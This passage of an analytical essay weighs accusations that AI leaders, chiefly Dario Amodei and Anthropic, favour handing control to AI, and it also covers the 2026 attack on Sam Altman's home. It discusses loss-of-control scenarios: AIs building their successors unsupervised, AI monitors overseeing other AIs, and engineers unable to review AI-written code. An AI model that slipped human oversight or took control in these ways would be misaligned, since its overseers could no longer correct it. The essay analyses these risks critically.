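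The fifth sign, and the most damaging to a debate, is that the charge is made instead of answering the opponent's argument. For example, pointing out that Verdon calls himself a post-humanist does not address the e/acc founders' serious argument against heavy regulation. They argue that officials work from simple models of an economy that is too complicated to predict, while competing firms can try many things at once and keep what works. A serious reply is that trial and error works only if somebody survives the errors. When a bad restaurant closes, other restaurateurs learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone.

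### One accusation that fails and one that holds

Torres's Truthdig essay discusses Page, Sutton, Verdon, Tan, Andreessen and several others, then places everyone mentioned so far on a spectrum of "pro-extinctionism".

The accusation fails against Andreessen because it attributes a group's view to him based on his association with e/acc. Torres quotes his statement that the machines work for us, but then suggests that such claims might be marketing. If friendly statements count as marketing and unfriendly ones as confessions, Andreessen has no way to clear himself. Torres also names no investment that he would have refused if he'd cared more about humans. His failure to explain how people would stay in control is a better ground for criticism.

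The charge that Verdon welcomes human replacement largely holds up. It rests on his own answer to a direct question, which fits what he and bayeslord had published five months earlier. He approves of the change and says he is working to bring it about, so he wasn't only making a forecast. But the question was about what the goal required, and he might also want humans to be around. He belongs with those who would accept replacement by conscious successors, and nothing quoted here shows that he wants humans to die. The charge that he is dangerous remains unproven. He doesn't run a frontier company, and Torres doesn't identify a decision at one that Verdon's philosophy changed.

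### Threats and violence in 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. The authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes it as a manifesto in favour of killing AI chief executives and investors. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

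Moreno-Gama's reported motive is fear that AI will kill everyone, which is different from believing that Altman wants it to. In posts quoted in eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, he wrote that the machines were already out of line with their makers' interests. Before the attack, reporters from Longview Investigations found him in an online group, where he was asking whether he would be banned for talking about violence. He told them he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing an insurance executive in 2024. Details about his mental health also emerged at a court hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Nothing in these reports shows that the charge of welcoming replacement played any part in the attack.

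The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) argued that the attack showed the dangers of "AI doom rhetoric". This repeats, from the other side, the mistake of judging a group by one person. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the violence. The campaign group PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organization but had posted about 34 messages on its forum, none of which explicitly called for violence. If AI might kill everyone, people need to hear about it, even though a few may react terribly.

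Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby, told a guard that one of the company's top executives was "going to be killed", and said he had come to warn someone, Ellis and colleagues report. That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin the children of its staff. Some threats have little to do with anyone's philosophy. South Korean police recently raided the home of a man who had threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters while chatting with Claude, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

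Careless use of the charge could make this worse. People who hear that AI is dangerous can vote, protest or write to a newspaper, but if they hear that a particular man is trying to have their children killed, they may decide that attacking him is self-defence. So a critic who has evidence only of recklessness should accuse the executive of recklessness, not of wanting human extinction. After someone threw a firebomb at his house, Altman accepted that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He has an obvious interest in gentler criticism, but the attack also gave him reason to worry about violence.

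The charge can also make it harder to find out what developers believe. Ellis and colleagues report that tech executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products in public. If people with unusual views about the future learn to keep quiet, outsiders will find it harder to identify those who hold successionist views.

### If every accusation counts as a smear

Dismissing every accusation also shields people who do hold the views in question. One researcher from a major AI company told a Vox journalist himself, over drinks, that he was okay with humans not surviving. If his colleagues treat any question about such views as an attack, he never has to defend his, and his employer never has to say whether people who share it help decide when a model is safe to release.

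Accelerationists who want more humans have a particular reason not to call the question a smear. Someone who accepts human extinction can do the same, so it doesn't distinguish the two positions. They would do better to answer the question, as Tan and Andreessen have. A denial is easy to make, so the next question should be about something that would cost the company money. An interviewer could ask whether people who refuse to merge with machines should keep the right to govern themselves, and which profitable product the company would give up to protect that right.

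## Applying the tests to Anthropic and the dispute over handing control to AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had to issue his own denial in November 2026, after Axios reported that many people at his company thought humanity should hand some of its decisions to superintelligent AI, and that critics took this to be his worldview too. Nobody had accused him of wanting humans to die out. By 5 December, writers who follow the company closely were publicly disagreeing about whether to believe him.

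### From an essay to a headline

The argument about handover began outside Anthropic. *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an essay defending handover that Scott Alexander published in October. Alexander says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, but that putting aligned AIs in positions of control might be the best way to serve human interests.

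Teslo attacked that vision on 11 November. Her most striking example was the AI company employee who could foresee no future except rule by a benevolent AI. She didn't say which company he worked for, so his view isn't evidence about Anthropic in particular.

Five days later, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a much larger audience. He wrote on X that many in the AI community believe humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand control of the world to AI. That description groups people who want this with people who dread it. Gurley and Teslo both quoted Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, who had spoken of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Parekh interprets Brown as expecting a handoff, which leaves open whether Brown would welcome it.

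Dean Ball's essay about the "silent consensus" appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills published her report on 25 November, and Amodei answered it on X the same day.

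The share listing probably made the story bigger but didn't start it. Ball had already given a version of his essay as a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. Anthropic's rivals would gain if investors were scared off, but neither Alexander nor Teslo runs a competing company.

### Six exhibits

Mills's case against Anthropic rests mainly on four remarks by Amodei, an old slide and an account of what some employees think. She quotes only a few words of each remark, so anyone who wants to use them as evidence against Amodei should check the recordings and the essay first. The table sorts all six items by whether they concern delegating tasks or governing people, and grades them on the scale used earlier for Sutton and the others.

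| Exhibit | Date | What it concerns | Wish or forecast | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in "life-critical" cases | February 2026 | Tasks | Wish | None |
| Autonomous weapons | February 2026 | Tasks | Conditional | None |
| AI leading research | November 2024 | Tasks | Forecast | None |
| AI distributing resources | 2024 | Governing | One possibility | Leans towards handover |
| "God in a box" slide | Several years ago | Governing | Unclear | Handover, if serious |
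| Consensus among some employees | November 2026 | Governing | Both | Handover, if accurate |

None of the six concerns replacing humans, so a critic who calls Anthropic successionist on this evidence is using the wrong word.

Amodei favoured letting AI take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" when he spoke to the New York Times. Supporters of this view usually cite self-driving cars. If a machine crashes less often than people do, letting it drive means giving up control of the car but no political power. He has also said that people will often want to "stay in charge" even where an AI would decide better, which is close to the opposite of handover. Still, "life-critical" is vague. It could cover a task such as choosing a dose of medicine, but also the choice of which patient gets the last bed in intensive care, a question of fairness that many people would want a human to answer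 for.

He told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. This is in tension with Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for such weapons, though a person can oppose a weapon today and expect to need it later. Using these weapons would mean delegating a task to AI, but an unusually dangerous one, because armies have always depended on soldiers who could refuse an order, and a government that could fight without them would have less need of its citizens' consent.

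The remark about research was distorted most in the retelling. Amodei predicted that AI systems would be the "PIs", or principal investigators, the scientists who run a laboratory, and that "they'll be ordering humans or other AI systems around". He was reversing the usual arrangement of a professor and graduate students. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, omits the laboratory context and states simply that AI systems "will be the leaders", which sounds like a forecast of government by machines.

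Amodei's most damaging statement is about resources. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described one possible economy in which AIs give resources to people according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He added that their judgement could be "derived from human values". Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, and people who depend on an AI for their income can't easily overrule it. But he raised this arrangement as a possibility, which isn't the same as recommending it.

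Parekh mentions, though Mills does not, that Amodei once named the AI-run Culture of Iain Banks's novels as the closest picture of a good future. Musk's praise for the same novels counted earlier as a sign that he leaned towards handing control to AI, so Amodei's remark has to count too. Parekh rates Amodei "ambiguous", which seems fair.

A slide that came out during litigation describes the better world Anthropic hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz looked for anything that conflicted with Amodei's denial, and the closest thing he found was a slide from a 2023 presentation on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. This may be the same slide or a different one, because Axios calls the slide from the litigation a "product vision" slide. Mowshowitz doubts that the slide he found went through full corporate approval.

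"Ruled" refers to government more plainly than any other word in the exhibits. But the phrase about a utopia ruled by a god in a box contradicts itself, because AI researchers use "box" to mean confinement, and a confined god would be taking orders. It reads like an employee's joke for colleagues. Axios nevertheless put it in the summary under its headline, as if people in 2026 were debating whether to create this utopia.

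The reported consensus is the most serious evidence because it is current, concerns authority and includes the word "should". According to Mills's sources, some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. This evidence is also the hardest to check. The employees who agree could be half the company or a few friends, and readers can't tell whether the "people familiar with internal discussions" still work there.

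### What Amodei denied

Amodei replied to the main argument for handover, that AIs would make better decisions. He compared rule by AI with autocracy. Castro reports that he argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, this wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Altman had also called handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference earlier that month.

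Amodei then distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei has mixed views on automating those tasks. He thinks more automation is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping some uses to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself.

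This denial is specific, and he had said similar things before he needed to. In January, he opened *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) by writing that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and asking whether its institutions were mature enough to wield it. That framing is odd for someone who hopes humanity will pass the power on to AI.

Amodei's denial also has gaps. He rejected the surrender of "free will", a phrase from the Axios headline, but the report itself made the smaller claim that people at Anthropic favour giving up some decision-making power. His own views also don't establish what his staff believe. Mowshowitz notes that Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, has disavowed the "silent consensus" too, but that is only one more person's view. The Straits Times points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier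 remarks. The passage on AIs distributing resources is difficult to place on the "tasks" side of the line he draws.

Amodei was vaguest on the issue that matters most, recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs that build better ones still. This could decide who is in charge afterwards. He wrote that "we may want limits" on it, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say where the limit should be. In the documents for its share listing, Anthropic stated that each new Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. In June it had put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 per cent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026).

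Delegating a task can turn into losing control of it, even if nobody decides to give up control. Suppose a company's engineers can carefully check 500 code changes a day, and AI writes 90 per cent of all changes. If there are 1,000 changes a day, AI writes 900 and the engineers can check more than half of those. If there are 20,000, AI writes 18,000 and the engineers can check fewer than 3 per cent. The AI's share of the work is the same, but the engineers now have to accept most of its changes unchecked.

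Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will have "no idea what is happening anymore" because finance, politics and science will be too complicated for them. Amodei could sincerely oppose handing control to AI and still help cause that loss of understanding.

Denying it also carries little risk for him. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. He posted less than a week after Anthropic became a listed company, on a day when its shares fell below their price on the day of the listing. Someone who secretly favored handing control to AI would have had good reason to write the same post. The denial therefore deserves some weight because it fits what he said before, but much less for its firmness.

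### Three rejoinders

Amodei also claimed that nobody who reads his essays and interviews carefully could reasonably think he favours rule by AI. Williams calls the belief that he does "a reasonable inference from his writing", and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. As further evidence, Williams says that handover is mainstream within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that the movement has great influence in AI safety and especially at Anthropic.

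The argument from surroundings is the weakest, since it assigns a group's view to an individual. Other leaders' statements are better evidence, but about those leaders and the company. The resources passage in Amodei's own writing and his fondness for the Culture make it reasonable to suspect him, but not to be sure, given a flat denial. Amodei goes too far in saying that no careful reader could suspect him, as does Williams in treating the suspicion as settled.

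Mowshowitz believes the denial but finds little comfort in it. He says it matches Amodei's other public statements, at least as far as he and "Opus" are aware, though Opus is one of Anthropic's own models and so not a fully independent source. He objects that opposing handover isn't a plan for avoiding it. If companies build AIs far cleverer than people, somebody has to explain what will keep those AIs from ending up in charge, and every proposal he has seen would either fail or lead to something worse. He concludes that "The Plan is No Plan". The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI.

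He gives the example of Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI. Barak would have AIs monitor other AIs and keep the trustworthy ones ahead, so that no untrustworthy one became powerful enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires Barak's post but points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Barak himself says people will lose control on the current path.

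A plan may still be possible. People have spent only a few years on the problem, and Mowshowitz says he would welcome a better idea. But he is right that companies are building the AI before they have a plan. He also mentions a more modest proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. This wouldn't prevent a handover, but it would give outsiders some warning of one.

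In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that if AI should answer to democratic processes, as Amodei says, voters should first decide whether anyone ought to build a machine meant to replace human labour. Nobody has asked them that, though Anthropic did help to consult about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values. The company decided what to do with their answers.

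Lovely also compares some of Amodei's statements. In February Amodei said that representative governments might have a say in that constitution, though he wouldn't try it yet because legislatures are slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine some kind of joint governance by democratic governments, and that it would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. On that timetable, voters would get their say after the most important decisions had been made.

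Lovely's objection may be the most serious of the three rejoinders, and it doesn't depend on what Amodei secretly wants. Amodei has a decent reason for not simply giving the technology to one government, which could abuse it as easily as a single company could. But that doesn't explain why he should decide in the meantime. The objection isn't evidence that he favors handing control to AI, though, and it applies just as well to Altman and Wang.

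### The accusers

Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, because they fear it will add to the public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, had just said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Executives who expect politicians to campaign like this would want voters to associate handing decisions to AI with a single rival company.

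Altman has the most obvious interest, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. He said that if people had to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future" in return for a cure for cancer, it would be "a terrible sales pitch", which is partly a complaint about marketing. But like Amodei, he passes the test of having raised the concern before it was useful. In September, two months before Anthropic's listing, he warned the United Nations Security Council that AI systems might make decisions people no longer understand or control.

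Wang wrote his post after Anthropic made a breakthrough on what Mills calls a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem, which any rival might have envied. 凤凰网 reports that he also found it hard to imagine humans controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement. Amodei, whom Wang's words seemed to criticise, wants limits for nearly the same reason, so the two agree about the task where delegation to AI could do most to decide who governs.

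Ball makes the most substantive argument, which is that people who regard human displacement as inevitable have misjudged its speed. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence against the more dramatic forecasts. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a firm may keep all its staff while AI can do only nine-tenths of their work, then dismiss them once it can do the rest.

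Ball admits he may be wrong. He said at Harvard that if companies run by AIs begin to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". The Harvard Crimson reports this alongside his rejection of the "forfeiture of human primacy". So his disagreement with people who expect a handover is partly about what will happen in business, and events could settle that part.

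Ball seems sincere. Three months before the Axios story, Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, set his team at OpenAI the question of how to restructure a free society to preserve individual rights and agency. Earlier, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, he worried about imbalances of power if AI companies became worth $50 trillion, a concern that doesn't flatter his present employer.

But Ball's target shifted. At Harvard he described a consensus across the AI industry, which would include OpenAI. To Axios he called it "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", which fits Anthropic better. He may only have been answering the question he was asked. The version published as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, carries a note that the views are his own, but OpenAI still chose to publish it the day before its rival's listing.

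### Whether the rivals differ

Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Microsoft's interests are unclear because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI and also competes with it.

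Amodei seems to be right about products. All these companies sell models that finish longer tasks with less supervision, and all of them say they understand the risks and have added safeguards. A company that meant something different by "human control" might refuse to sell an agent that acts without a person's approval, and lose customers to companies that sell one. In the remarks that started the dispute, neither Altman nor Wang pointed to anything like this.

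Their plans are also similar. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that when Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman replied within hours that "we will do the same". OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence, published on 30 November, five days after Amodei's taunt, goes further on paper. It is firmer than "we may want limits", but it will mean more if OpenAI ever holds back a model because of it.

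Amodei's countercharge is itself positioning. Anthropic markets itself as the company that takes hard questions seriously, and days after selling shares to the public, its chief executive was telling them that his competitors only repeat slogans.

### A target that asks for regulation

Accelerationists complain that critics use the charge against people who oppose new rules, but that doesn't describe this case. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Anthropic had pushed for laws on transparency, controls on chip exports and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs, and that these were "not enough". Ball, by contrast, has been wary of early rules. He told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

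Anthropic's record on regulation has flaws. In October somebody leaked its draft of a federal AI bill, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic wants the rules it would have written itself. But OpenAI asks for rules too, so a dispute over regulation can't explain why its executives and Amodei are trading insults, and competition is a better explanation.

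Amodei has also faced nearly the opposite accusation. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that allies of President Trump set out in September to make him the face of AI "doomerism". He had told his own readers in January to avoid doomerism, by which he meant thinking about the risks in a quasi-religious way. Two months after the September campaign began, he was accused of wanting a machine to rule the world. One person could hold both views, as Teslo's resigned employee did, but it seems at least as likely that the head of a leading AI company attracts whatever accusation is current.

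### The five links

The table below applies the chain from belief to danger to Anthropic, with lasting loss of human control as the harm. The percentages are rough judgements about the next few years, and each assumes that the links above it hold. The last column covers whether each link holds for at least one of Anthropic's other leaders.

| Link | Amodei | Another Anthropic leader |
|---|---|---|
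| Favours handover | 25% | 85% |
| Has the discretion to act on it | 80% | 40% |
| Decides something differently because of it | 15% | 15% |
| The decision makes lasting loss of control likelier | 70% | 70% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 50% | 50% |
| All five | about 1% | about 2% |

Amodei probably doesn't favour handover. His denial is consistent with his record, and only the resources passage and the Culture remark are strong evidence that he does. Confidence in this is moderate, since he would deny favouring handover whether or not he did. Some other leader at Anthropic likely favours it, given the explicit statements that Williams describes and the mood that Mills's sources report. The probability that Amodei favours successionism is a few per cent at most, because none of the evidence considered here points to it.

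The discretion test gives the most certain result. Amodei can clearly make costly choices, since he has delayed a model by at least six weeks and turned down the Pentagon's terms. A colleague who wanted to make such a choice would usually have to persuade him and the others.

The third link is weak for both. Nobody has identified a decision that Anthropic made because someone there thought AI should govern. The best place to look for one is in how much of the work of building the next Claude the company leaves to Claude. But its competitors are automating the same work, and its latest choices, the delay and the transfer of staff to safety work, go in the other direction. Confidence here is low because a decision not to supervise something leaves few records.

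If a leader believed AIs ought to be in charge and so let them design their successors with little supervision, the fourth link would probably hold. An AI that had built several generations of its successors might be impossible to bring back under control. The figure isn't higher because the belief might instead affect something minor, such as how politely Claude may refuse a request. The last link has about even odds. Staff, outside evaluators or a government might intervene, but only if they noticed in time.

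Someone who trusts Williams could raise Amodei's first figure from 25 to 90 per cent, and the total would rise from about 1 per cent to about 4. A memo in which Amodei loosened supervision because he wanted AI to govern would matter far more, because it would settle the first three links at once and leave a 35 per cent chance of disaster. So whether he meant his denial, which took up most of the argument in November, matters less than what Anthropic lets Claude do unsupervised. None of these figures includes the outcome Mowshowitz fears, in which AIs end up in charge even though every chief executive opposed it.
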